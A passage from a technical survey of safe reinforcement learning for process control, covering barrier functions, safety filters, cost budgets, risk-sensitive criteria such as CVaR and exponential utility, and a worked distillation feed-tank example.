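If the process starts with $h\ge 0$ and the controller satisfies this inequality at every step, $h$ never becomes negative. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) points out that the margin $h$ can shrink no faster than exponentially. With $\kappa=0.2$, for example, each step leaves at least 80 per cent of the previous step's margin.

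The plain distance $0.75-y$ is not a barrier function during the surge, because no permitted outflow satisfies the inequality at 0.74. Subtracting the unavoidable rise solves this. With $k$ surge steps still to come, let

$$h(y,k)=0.75-y-0.02\,k$$

At full outflow the level rises by 0.02 while $k$ falls by 1, so $h$ stays the same and the inequality holds.

Suppose the level is 0.57 with four surge steps to come. Then $h=0.10$, and with $\kappa=0.2$ it must be at least 0.08 after the next step. By then $k$ will be 3, so the level may be at most 0.61, which means

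$$0.57+0.1\,(1.25-u)\le0.61\quad\Longrightarrow\quad u\ge0.85$$

If the policy proposes an outflow of 0.8, the filter raises it to 0.85. If the policy keeps proposing 0.8, the filter raises it to 0.89 on the next step and 0.92 on the one after, so it intervenes gradually. With $\kappa=1$, the filter would allow any outflow at first and then intervene more abruptly. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that smaller values of $\kappa$ keep the process further from the boundary.

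The reachability value $V$ is itself a barrier function, because in every state some action keeps it from falling. With $\kappa=1$, it gives the least restrictive filter possible. Other barrier functions may be easier to find, but they can exclude states that are safe.

### Correcting the proposed action

When an action has several parts, a filter also has to decide which of them to change. A *safety layer* looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, make this fast by assuming that each part of the action has a proportional effect on the quantity to be limited. If $c$ is the present value of that quantity, $C$ its limit and $g$ the list of effects, the layer solves

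$$\min_u\;\tfrac12\|u-\hat u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+g^\top u\le C$$

for the proposed action $\hat u$. The solution is

$$u=\hat u-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{c+g^\top\hat u-C}{g^\top g}\Big\}$$

For example, suppose a reactor is at 96 degrees with a limit of 100, and has two heaters that add 3 and 4 degrees per step at full power. The policy proposes full power for both, which would bring the reactor to 103. Then $\lambda=3/25=0.12$, and the layer reduces the heaters to 0.64 and 0.52 of full power, for a predicted temperature of exactly 100. The layer reduces the stronger heater more because the same reduction in its power lowers the temperature further.

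Dalal and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict $g$ from the state, using 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They tested the layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship. With the layer, the learner never violated a limit in any of ten training runs per task, while a learner penalized for going near the walls did so in a significant share of episodes. These results exclude the earlier random episodes, some of which could end in a violation. In a real plant, they would set a conservative limit and have a backup controller take over when the system reached it.

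The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, and it covers only the next step. To allow for inertia, Dalal and colleagues tightened the limits, so that a ball in a box from 0 to 1 had to stay between 0.1 and 0.9. A fixed margin of 0.08 would protect the tank from the surge, but the controller couldn't use that part of the tank even when there was no surge.

A *predictive safety filter* looks further ahead. Before each action, it searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must respect every limit for $N$ steps and end in a set that the designer knows to be control-invariant. The filter applies only the first action of the plan and then searches again. The designer needs just a small invariant set, such as levels near 0.5 under normal inflow, because the filter finds a route into it. The drawback is that the filter must solve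 an optimisation problem at every step.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Some harm does build up, as corrosion does, and the user may want to limit the total in every single run. Sootla and colleagues turn such a limit into a condition on each step. Since safety costs cannot be negative, the total stays within the budget $d$ exactly when the running total does so at every step. They track the remaining budget as

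$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d$$

and require $z_t\ge0$ throughout. Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting, because later costs count for less and the same remainder covers more of them. With $d=2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a cost of 1 in the first step leaves $z=1.11$. A step without cost raises this to 1.23, and another cost of 1 reduces it to 0.26. A third would make it negative. With a budget of zero, any safety cost at all breaks the limit, so the method also covers ordinary state-wise constraints.

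The learner observes the running total, here as $z$, and receives a penalty once the total exceeds the limit, as in the method of Jiang and colleagues. When Sootla and colleagues hid $z$ from the learner in the double pendulum task, the policy left part of its budget unused and performed much worse.

The experiments used three standard algorithms on a pendulum that had to swing upright, with five training runs each and 100 test runs per policy. With the added budget variable, every test run stayed within the limit, whereas CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms exceeded it in some runs. On a harder navigation task, a few runs still went over budget. The theory requires an infinite penalty, and using a finite one brings back the problem of choosing its size. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but at 10,000 the number rose again, probably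 for numerical reasons. The method does not prevent violations during training.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same recursion to permit only actions whose safety cost does not exceed the remaining budget. This rule can fail in the same way as a check on the tank at 0.74. If the remaining budget is 0.1 and every available action has a safety cost of 0.5, no action is permitted. They therefore assume an emergency stop that returns the process to its starting state, and they penalise the action that made the stop necessary. A laboratory robot may have such a stop, but nobody can reset a tank during a surge.

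### When a filter costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not lower the final return if it is *perfect*, meaning that it replaces every action that might lead out of the largest control-invariant set and leaves all other actions unchanged. Many researchers expect a filter to lower the final return and also to slow learning.

The learner interacts with the tank and its filter as a single process, in which outflows of 0.6 and 0.8 may have the same effect. Standard algorithms can learn to control this process, and their convergence guarantees still hold. The filter leaves every safe action available and stops unsafe ones from taking effect, so the best return in the filtered process equals that of the best policy that never fails.

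The theorem requires that every run starts inside the invariant set, that rewards are bounded, and that the process and filter do not change over time. The filter must also stay on after training. The comparison covers only zero-risk policies, so a user who would accept one violation in twenty runs may still give up some reward. A filter that confines the process to a smaller set than necessary can lower the return further, because the best safe policy may pass through states the filter forbids.

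Oh and colleagues tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. They used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a reachability value, then built two filters from them. The value filter used only the learned value. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop.

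With the rollout filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. With the value filter, it had some, but fewer than with CPO or with an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the final returns of CPO and the unfiltered learner, and on the circle task the learner with the rollout filter earned clearly higher returns than the other methods. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the learner from wasting experience on crashes into the wall.

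The counts cover only the training of the driving policy, which took 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The fallback had already trained for 2 million steps in the simulator. The rollout filter also used a simulator of the same environment the car was driving in, which is not possible with a real physical system. The comparison with CPO is less convincing than the one with the unfiltered learner because CPO used much smaller networks.

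### A filter for four tanks

A learned filter may need neither an accurate model nor a heavy calculation at every step. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, start from a predictive safety filter for a linear process. This filter plans by solving a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Engineers normally derive the constraints from the model, but Yin and colleagues learn them by trial and error and run only about ten solver iterations.

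The filter's own reward penalizes violations and changes to the proposed action. It also gives a bonus for every step survived and a penalty for ending early, to discourage the learner from failing on purpose.

One of their tests used the quadruple tank, a standard laboratory process with four connected tanks and two inputs. The levels had to stay between 0 and 20. The controller behind the filter was either a standard linear one with noise added to its actions, or a crude one that applied full input for 50 steps and then none. Yin and colleagues compared their filter with a model-based predictive filter and an ordinary neural network trained as a filter. All three prevented every violation, so the table shows how far each one changed the proposed actions, as a sum of squared differences:

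| Controller | Unsafe steps without a filter | Change by model-based filter | Change by ordinary network | Change by learned program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, noise 0.2 | 2.35% | almost 0 | 5.38 | 0.03 |
| Linear, noise 1 | 41.02% | 3.96 | 38.39 | 15.47 |
| Linear, noise 5 | 49.14% | 9.26 | 54.85 | 25.27 |
| Full input, then none | 93.63% | 62.01 | 55.62 | 60.73 |

With the linear controller, the model-based filter interfered least, as expected, because the study's tank model is linear and the filter was designed for linear processes. The learned program's advantage here was speed, since it needed about 120 times fewer arithmetic operations per step.

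The ranking changed in a task where a cart had to balance a pole, and the model-based filter used a linear approximation of a nonlinear process. When the cart followed a moving target with a noise level of 5, 23 per cent of steps were unsafe without a filter and 68 per cent were unsafe with the model-based filter. A filter with the wrong model can therefore be less safe than using no filter. The learned program had no violations in this test.

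Yin and colleagues also derive a certificate for the learned filter. It requires solving another optimisation problem to find the worst combination of safe state and proposed action. If even that combination leads to a safe next state, the filter always keeps the system safe. However, the certificate uses the linear model, which training did not use, ignores disturbances, and assumes that the solver runs until it converges instead of stopping after ten iterations. The evidence for the tanks therefore consists of simulated runs, 100 for each setting.

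### What a filter needs to know

A filter needs a model only of what matters for safety, and that model can be simple. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) used a filter to keep a simulated water tank from running dry or overflowing. The filter also had to keep the inflow switch in position for three steps after each change. A program computed the filter in less than a second from a simplified model of the tank, without information about the reward. Learners with the filter reached an optimal policy considerably sooner than those without it.

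No model can guarantee safety at every step if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that the process will then eventually leave the safe set with probability 1, whatever the controller does. The feed tank's inflows are normally distributed, so no perfect filter can exist for it. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives an example in which even the best action has at least a 30 per cent chance of failure in a single step.

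Mestres and colleagues respond by limiting the number of steps and accepting some risk. In every safe state, the controller must have an action that satisfies the barrier inequality with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is then at least $(1-\delta)^H$. For the tank's sixteen steps and a risk threshold of 0.05, $\delta$ may be at most 0.0032. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance of the next margin, their condition requires the mean to exceed the required margin by almost 18 standard deviations. If the next margin is known to be normally distributed, 2.7 standard deviations are enough. Few tanks can accommodate 18, so in practice the guarantee depends on knowing the distribution of the disturbances well.

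### Learned filters and unfamiliar policies

A learned filter can fail when the policy moves into situations that the filter's training data did not cover. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents this for filters with an added safety margin, set to cover most prediction errors in data from one policy. When new policies were trained with the filter, the same margin covered between 0.3 and 95 per cent of prediction errors, depending on the policy. On a cart and pole, a corrected evaluation found violations in about 14 per cent of steps, where an earlier one had found none.

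In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai let the filter adjust during operation by comparing its predictions with what happens and switching to the fallback earlier after large errors. In simulations with a car and a Safety Gymnasium task, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar situations. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft, since the filter has to make errors before it can correct for them. Such errors may be acceptable when a prediction is slightly wrong and the system is well inside the limits, but not when the error causes the first overflow.

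### Blocking useful actions

A filter can also be too cautious, and lowering its threshold may not help if it cannot distinguish safe states from dangerous ones. Suppose a gauge rounds the tank's level to the nearest tenth, so 0.66 and 0.74 both read 0.7. At the start of a four-step surge, 0.66 is safe and 0.74 is not, but the filter has to treat them alike.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this effect for filters that work with a learned, compressed description of camera images. It divides the descriptions into cells and counts the safe transitions that share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse these safe transitions in order to refuse the unsafe ones. Of three designs, the one with a separate network trained to recognise danger had the lowest count. Its filter removed most collisions, and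 the robot reached as many goals as it did without a filter. However, the robot touched the walls more often than with the other filters. Adding safety labels to the training of the general-purpose description made little difference.

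## Whether the spread of returns can reveal the danger: the feed tank test

With penalties, risk limits, cost budgets and filters, someone must specify in advance which states are dangerous. The older view treats risk as a property of the returns, so the designer supplies only a reward and a preference for dependable results. The learner then avoids whatever makes its returns collapse, including causes nobody listed. For the feed tank, the two views lead to opposite controllers.

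### Measures based on the return

Suppose a steady trading strategy earns 9 in every run, while a gamble earns 12 in nine runs out of ten and loses 8 in the tenth. The gamble has the higher average, 10, so ordinary reinforcement learning chooses it. A cautious trader might prefer the steady strategy, and *R2L* (2025) lists several criteria that would make a learner choose it too.

One option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return, which gives the objective $E[R]-k\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$. The gamble's variance is 36, so with $k=0.05$ its score falls to 8.2. A designer can instead cap the variance. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) recommends the variance penalty for manufacturing and process control, where engineers already think in terms of process variability and want a single interpretable parameter.

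*Exponential utility* replaces the average return by

$$U_\beta(R)=\frac1\beta\log E\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

with a negative $\beta$ for a cautious learner. At $\beta=-0.1$ the gamble is worth about 7.1. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, show that for small $\beta$ this is roughly $E[R]+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$, so it also penalises variance, but it takes account of rare large losses that the variance understates. As $\beta$ goes to minus infinity, only the worst possible outcome counts, here −8. That limit is the *worst-case criterion*, which Geibel and Wysotzki trace to earlier work in the field, along with a milder version that ignores bad outcomes below a chosen probability.

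*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, averages a chosen fraction of outcomes, starting from the worst. For the gamble, it is −8 over the worst tenth of runs and 2 over the worst fifth.

Exponential utility is awkward to learn. Its parameter has no direct meaning in terms of variance, its values can grow exponentially, and *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that the best policy may have to change over time even in an unchanging process. Neuneier and Mihatsch avoided some of these difficulties by changing the learning rule instead of the return. A learner normally corrects its estimate $v$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the latest result $x$ and $v$. As Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, summarise it, the changed rule is

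$$v\leftarrow v+\alpha\,w\,(x-v),\qquad w=\begin{cases}1-\kappa & \text{if } x\ge v\\ 1+\kappa & \text{if } x<v\end{cases}$$

With $\kappa$ above zero, a disappointment changes the estimate more than a pleasant surprise of the same size does. At $\kappa=0.5$ the estimate for the gamble settles at 7, because there the nine good results in ten raise it by $0.9\times0.5\times5$ on average and the bad one lowers it by $0.1\times1.5\times15$, which is the same amount. The learner therefore prefers the steady 9. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the worst case.

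### The case for watching only the return

These measures suit harms that already lower the reward. A trader's losses are part of the trader's return, and *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019) uses Neuneier and Mihatsch's transformation to train a trading agent. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse that limits the CVaR of its penalties for running out of stock, so that a rare surge in demand does not cause a very large loss. The harm can also be physical. In a grid world that Delétang and colleagues built, wind often blows the agent off course, and the agent loses one point for each step in the water, as much as it gains by reaching its goal, so low returns there are a fair sign of danger.

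Caution about returns can also protect against errors in the model. Noorani and colleagues use a known result that, for negative $\beta$, exponential utility equals the lowest value of

$$E_{\hat P}[R]+\frac{1}{|\beta|}\,D(\hat P,P)$$

over all alternative distributions $\hat P$ of what may happen in a run. $P$ is the distribution in training and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. An imaginary opponent may thus make the process worse but pays for every departure from the training conditions. The more negative $\beta$ is, the less the opponent pays.

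They derive a limit on the probability of a poor run from this. If conditions in use differ from training by a divergence of at most $\epsilon$, and no return can exceed $R_{\max}$, then

$$P(R\le\xi)\le\frac{R_{\max}-U_\beta+\epsilon/|\beta|}{R_{\max}-\xi}$$

With a maximum return of 100, a utility of 95 and $\epsilon/|\beta|=1$, at most one run in ten can return 40 or less. In simulation, controllers were trained to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary controller's performance fell considerably when the length changed, while the one trained with exponential utility handled the change better. Training did not require labelling short or long poles as dangerous. But a fallen pole earns no further reward in this task, so the dangerous outcome also lowers the return.

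### The tank problem and its origin

The feed tank comes from a real engineering problem, described in *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows* (Li, Wendt and colleagues, 2002). A distillation column's feed arrives from other plants at uncertain rates and collects in a tank, and the column should run steadily on as little energy as possible. Li and colleagues split the problem into two steps. The first plans a smooth flow out of the tank while keeping the tank's level within its range with a chosen probability. Because the tank absorbs the uncertainty, the second can plan the column's heating and reflux (the liquid returned to the top of the column) without accounting for randomness. They also calculated the highest probability that any plan could reach, so that users would not choose a higher one, and tested the resulting policies on a pilot column.

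Geibel and Wysotzki took up only the first step, in simulation. They kept its settings for the level and the preferred outflow, and chose the range of outflows in preliminary experiments. The inflows follow a joint normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their means are 1.8 for the first two steps, 1.5 for the next two and 0.7 for the two after that. The means then fall to 0.5 and 0.3, stay at 0.2 for five steps, and rise to 0.6 and then to 1.2 for the last two. The correlation between two inflows is 0.95 if they are one step apart and falls by 0.05 for every further step, so a run that begins with more inflow than usual tends to continue that way.

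### A perfect return and a 43 per cent risk

The controller that always lets out 0.8 earns the best possible return, exactly zero, in every run, with no variance. But its average level after four steps is 0.74, close to the upper limit, and the standard deviation of the level after $n$ steps is

$$0.1\times0.05\times\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between inflows $i$ and $j$, and the sum runs over the first $n$ inflows. For $n=4$ the sum is 15. Four of these come from each inflow paired with itself and the other eleven from the pairs of different inflows. The standard deviation is therefore 0.0194, and the upper limit is only about half a standard deviation above the mean. The chance that the level exceeds 0.75 at that step is 0.30.

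The inflow then drops, and the average level falls to 0.32 after fourteen steps. By then the standard deviation has grown to 0.0613, which gives a chance of about 0.13 that the level is below 0.25. The two failures almost never occur in the same run, since one needs unusually high inflows and the other unusually low ones. Almost every run that crosses a limit does so at one of these two times, so the total risk is about 0.43.

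Much of this danger comes from the correlation between inflows. If the inflows were independent, the chance of exceeding the upper limit after four steps would be 0.16, and the chance of being below the lower limit after fourteen steps would be about one in ten thousand.

A more careful plan lets out 0.875 for four steps to make room for the surge, then 0.8 for two steps, 0.75 for the next eight to save liquid for the dry period, and 0.8 again at the end. Its risk is about 0.12, roughly four-fifths of it from low inflows late in the run and the rest from the early surge. If every run continues to the last step, its return is always −0.0425:

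| Plan | Return in every run | Variance of the return | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant outflow of 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Careful plan | −0.0425 | 0 | 0.12 |

Both plans satisfy a limit on variance, so the constant plan is chosen for its higher average return. Exponential utility, CVaR and the worst-case criterion also rank the constant plan first, because its return is higher in every run. The same holds for any criterion that depends only on the distribution of returns and never ranks a lower return above a higher one. Noorani and colleagues' bound on poor returns does not rule out the constant plan either, since that plan never has a poor return, however much the inflows change.

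A controller that monitors the gauge can be safer still. It changes the outflow when the inflow is unusual, so its returns vary from run to run, and a penalty on variance lowers its score.

### What the learners achieved

Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller with their method of raising the weight on the return until the risk reaches its limit. The *closed-loop* controller sees the time and the current level. The *open-loop* controller sees only the time and its own past actions, so it ends up with a fixed list of sixteen outflows, like the plan of Li and colleagues. They trained each kind ten times and estimated the results from 1,000 test runs per policy. The table shows the squared deviation from the preferred outflow, added up over a run, so lower is better:

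| Controller | Limits required to hold with probability 0.8 | With probability 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Li and colleagues' plan | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Closed-loop learning | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| Open-loop learning | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

Closed-loop learning reduced the deviation by 38 per cent at the looser requirement and by 59 per cent at the stricter one. These reductions mainly show the value of measuring the tank level, rather than the value of learning. Because the inflows are so strongly correlated, the level after four steps is a good guide to the rest of the run. The total inflow up to then has a correlation of about 0.86 with the total over fourteen steps. A controller with a gauge can therefore find out whether a run is wet or dry, whereas a fixed plan has to prepare for both. When Geibel and Wysotzki also gave the learner the two previous levels, its performance improved further for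 many settings of the weight.

A planner that recalculates after each step would have been a fairer comparison. Geibel and Wysotzki mention this option but did not test it. Garrido describes a planner for a distillation feed tank that works this way in *A Multistage Stochastic Programming Approach in Real-Time Process Control*.

Open-loop learning is the closer comparison. The learner's deviation was 15 per cent lower than that of Li and colleagues' plan at the looser requirement of 0.8, and 29 per cent higher at the stricter one. The lower deviation is odd, because Li and colleagues optimised the same kind of plan with mathematics designed for it. Their solution may not have been quite optimal, or the learned plans may have gone slightly over the risk limit. Geibel and Wysotzki's comparison does not include the measured risk of the learned policies, which would show which explanation is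 right. The learners' runs also end at the first error, and if the test runs did too, any deviations after an error were not counted.

All three methods could be made very safe, but this made the deviations larger. The highest probability of staying within the limits was 0.999 for Li and colleagues' method, 1.0 for closed-loop learning in its test runs, and 0.99 for open-loop learning.

Geibel and Wysotzki then ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm on the tank with different values of $\kappa$. It found the constant outflow of 0.8. Changing $\kappa$ made no useful difference because, once the learner has settled on this policy, every result matches its estimate of zero, leaving no prediction errors for $\kappa$ to enlarge or shrink. This outcome could have been predicted from the calculation above, so the experiment confirms a point of logic but does not measure how often such cases arise.

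They had also found something similar on their grid of 36 cells, where only reaching a goal earns a reward. Every policy there has the same worst-case return, zero, and a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no more variance in its return than one that heads for the goals.

### Limits on the concentrations

The fuller version of the task adds limits on the mixture in the tank. The share of the first substance starts at 0.2 and must stay between 0.1 and 0.4, and the second substance makes up the rest. At the start of each run, the incoming concentrations are randomly set to be mostly above or mostly below their usual values. A single normal distribution cannot describe this, and the concentrations also follow nonlinear equations, so the problem is hard for an approach like that of Li and colleagues, which relies on linear equations and normal distributions to solve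 the simpler task.

The learning method needed no change, but the lowest risk it reached was 0.062, so a user with a risk threshold of 0.05 would have had no acceptable policy. The controller can influence the concentrations only indirectly, through the tank's level, since a fuller tank dilutes the inflow more. Geibel and Wysotzki expected measurements of the inflow, or a record of past levels, to lower the risk. They did not establish whether the remaining risk came from the plant or from the learner's limited information.

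### Putting the danger into the return

A defender of return-based measures could object that the test is unfair because the reward leaves out overflow, which an engineer who cares about it ought to include. With a penalty of 1 for an error, the constant plan's average return drops to −0.43 and the careful plan's to about −0.16, so even an ordinary learner would choose the careful plan.

The objection is right, but adding the penalty gives up the main advantage of the return-based view, because the engineer must then list the error states and choose the penalty's size. With the penalty, the measures do reflect the danger, though some reflect it poorly. If failure incurs a penalty of $p$ and nothing else affects the return, the variance is $p^2\rho(1-\rho)$, which peaks at a risk of one half and is zero when failure is certain. With $p=10$ and $k=0.2$, a policy that fails in 80 per cent of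 runs scores $-8-3.2=-11.2$, while one that always fails scores −10, so penalising variance gives certain failure the better score. CVaR does not have this fault, but over the worst tenth of runs it cannot distinguish a risk of 0.12 from one of 0.43, since the worst tenth consists entirely of failures in both cases.

### The same measures on a safety cost

A better reply is to keep the reward unchanged and apply the measures to a separate safety cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* allows each measure to be applied to either the return or the cost.

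If the cost of a run is 1 when it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, the measures add no information beyond the risk $\rho$. The CVaR over the worst share $a$ of runs is $\rho/a$, or 1 if $\rho$ is larger than $a$, so limiting CVaR to 0.5 over the worst tenth of runs is the same as setting a risk threshold of 0.05. Exponential utility rises whenever $\rho$ does.

The measures become useful when some violations are worse than others. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines risk as both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm, and measures it by the CVaR of the total safety cost. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the same quantity for a mobile robot, with costs that begin before a collision so that the robot learns to keep its distance. Under such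 a measure, a long flood of the tank would count for more than a brief reading of 0.76.

A better measure does not guarantee that a learner can meet the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tried to bring the average cost of the worst tenth of runs within budget on simulated robots. On two running tasks with speed limits, several methods succeeded while keeping a good return, including ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with a lower budget. On a navigation task full of hazards, every attempt failed, including those that estimated the CVaR directly. As the pressure to avoid cost increased, the robots stopped earning reward but still had very costly runs. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that controlling the worst runs depends on whether the policy can often produce runs that are both safe and rewarding.

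### Exponential utility inside a safety filter

Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, use the exponential formula from the return-based tradition to limit the chance of leaving a safe set. They first train a backup policy solely to keep the expected total safety cost low. Let $W(x)$ be that expected cost from state $x$. They choose a limit $L$ such that every state with $W(x)\le L$ is safe.

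The process is random, so an action leads to an uncertain next state $x'$ and an uncertain value $W(x')$. The filter permits an action only if

$$\frac1\beta\log E\big[e^{\beta W(x')}\big]\le \ell$$

for some target $\ell$ below $L$. This is the formula for $U_\beta$ again, but $\beta$ is positive because high costs are bad. If the proposed action fails the test, the filter uses the nearest one that passes, as a safety layer does.

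The condition limits a probability for a simple reason. The quantity $e^{\beta(W(x')-L)}$ is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever $W(x')$ exceeds $L$. Its average is therefore at least the probability of that event, and the filter's condition keeps this average from exceeding $e^{\beta(\ell-L)}$. So

$$P\big(W(x')>L\big)\le e^{-\beta(L-\ell)}$$

The tank's threshold of 0.05 requires a risk per step of at most 0.0032, so $\beta(L-\ell)$ must be at least 5.75. With a gap of 2 between target and limit, $\beta$ must be at least about 2.9. If engineers raise $\beta$ too far for more safety, rare bad outcomes get so much weight that no action passes the test. Lederer and colleagues compare this to the "neurotic breakdown" in older work on exponential utility, in which a controller becomes too cautious to act.

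The guarantee needs a known probability distribution over the possible dynamics. With unbounded noise, it covers only one step at a time, so it weakens as the run gets longer. If the disturbances have a known bound, Lederer and colleagues can give a guarantee for all time, but that guarantee is probably useful only when the disturbances are small and the process is close to linear.

One simulation shows the effect of the exponential formula. A vehicle had to drive around a circular obstacle, and its filter allowed for uncertainty only in the vertical direction. A filter with a uniformly stricter limit kept the vehicle away from the obstacle on all sides. The exponential filter kept it away above and below but let it pass close by on the sides, where uncertainty hardly affected the safety cost. The spread that matters here is the spread of the safety cost, which measures danger.

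In a second simulation, a two-legged running robot of uncertain weight earned more reward the faster it ran but had to stay below a speed limit. Raising $\beta$ or lowering the target led to fewer violations and less reward. A predictive safety filter had about as few violations as the most cautious settings but earned less reward, perhaps because its longer look-ahead made the optimisation harder. The software heavily penalised breaking the safety condition instead of forbidding it, so that the robot could recover after a violation. The results therefore show a usable trade-off between violations and reward but do not test the guarantee.

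### What is still in dispute

Lederer and colleagues' filter uses both exponential utility and error states, so there is little reason to choose between them. The two views still differ on whether someone has to specify which states are dangerous. The feed tank test shows that someone must when the danger doesn't affect the reward, because a learner that looks only at returns cannot find it, however it measures their spread. In the pole-balancing task, at the other extreme, every failure reduces the reward, so the learner doesn't need a list of dangerous states.

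In most real plants, the return probably reflects the danger in part. An overflow might interrupt the feed an hour later and reduce the return slightly, or do so only in some runs. A complete list of error states is also hard to write, so adding caution about returns to a limit on the listed states might catch some of the dangers the list misses. The tank experiment can't show how many, because its reward doesn't reflect the danger at all.

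A suitable experiment would vary how much each kind of failure lowers the reward and leave some failures off the learner's list of error states. It would train one set of controllers with a risk limit alone and another with the same limit plus a return-based measure, adjust both to the same average return, and count the unlisted failures. If the second set had clearly fewer, it would be worth using return-based measures alongside the list, though they still could not replace it for a tank like this one.

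## Whether a limit on average cost also limits the chance of failure

Most methods for constrained reinforcement learning limit average cost, but the user often cares about the probability of failure. Suppose a regular policy spends exactly 2 steps outside the safe limits in every episode, while a sporadic policy spends 40 steps outside them in 5 per cent of episodes and none in the rest. Both average 2 unsafe steps per episode, so both meet a cost budget of 2. But the probability of leaving the safe limits during an episode is 1 for the regular policy and 0.05 for the sporadic policy.

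Which policy is safer depends on the kind of harm. If each unsafe step wears a seal by the same amount, the two policies do equal damage over a year. If an unsafe step is a collision, the regular policy crashes in every episode. If the equipment can withstand up to 25 unsafe steps in an episode, the regular policy does no damage, while the sporadic one breaks something in one episode out of twenty.

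### What an average guarantees

Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Count a failure as 1 if $N$ is at least 1, and as 0 otherwise. This count can never exceed $N$, so its average cannot exceed the average of $N$:

$$P(N\ge1)\le E[N]$$

A budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees a risk of at most 0.05. Many benchmark studies use a budget of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, for which the inequality gives an uninformative bound of 25, since a probability can't exceed 1. A policy that uses the whole budget may have a risk as low as 0.025, if one episode in forty is unsafe from start to finish, or as high as 1. The budget does ensure that at most a quarter of episodes have 100 or more unsafe steps.

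The exact relation between the two quantities is

$$E[N]=P(N\ge1)\times E[N\mid N\ge1]$$

The last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that fail. It is 2 for the regular policy and 40 for the sporadic one. Geibel and Wysotzki's runs end at the first error, so it is 1 and the average cost equals the risk. When it is larger, the budget is stricter than it needs to be. For example, if an overflow of the feed tank typically lasts four steps, a budget of 0.05 limits the risk to 0.0125.

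If the budget were raised to 0.2 to compensate, the learner could meet it with overflows that last a single step and occur in 20 per cent of runs. This is possible because making failures shorter lowers the average cost as much as making them rarer.

### Failures late in a long episode

The inequality also requires undiscounted costs. With $\gamma=0.99$, an unsafe step at step 50 counts as 0.61, and one at step 300 counts as $0.99^{300}\approx0.049$. A policy that is certain to fail once, at step 300, therefore stays within a limit of 0.05 on average discounted cost.

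*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where discounting would be appropriate. A discounted total is equivalent to an ordinary total over an episode that ends at a random time, here with a probability of 1 per cent after each step. Only about 5 per cent of such episodes reach step 300. The late failure is therefore unlikely if a machine may really be switched off at any moment, but a batch process that always runs for 400 steps will fail every time.

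### Seven kinds of limit

Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations of a safety limit and work out how they relate. One formulation can be *transformed* into a second if the second can permit exactly the same policies as the first. The first is a *conservative approximation* of the second if every policy the first permits also satisfies the second.

| What the limit applies to | Requirement | Relation to other formulations |
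|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average total stays within a budget | Transforms into a limit on expected cost at each step |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | The average number of visits stays within a budget | Special case of expected total cost |
| Probability of any unsafe state | The risk stays within $\omega$ | A budget of $\omega$ on expected undiscounted visits approximates it conservatively |
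| Expected cost at each step | Each step's average stays within that step's limit | Covers both limits on expected totals |
| Total cost of every run | The total stays within a budget with probability 1 | Transforms into a changing limit at each step |
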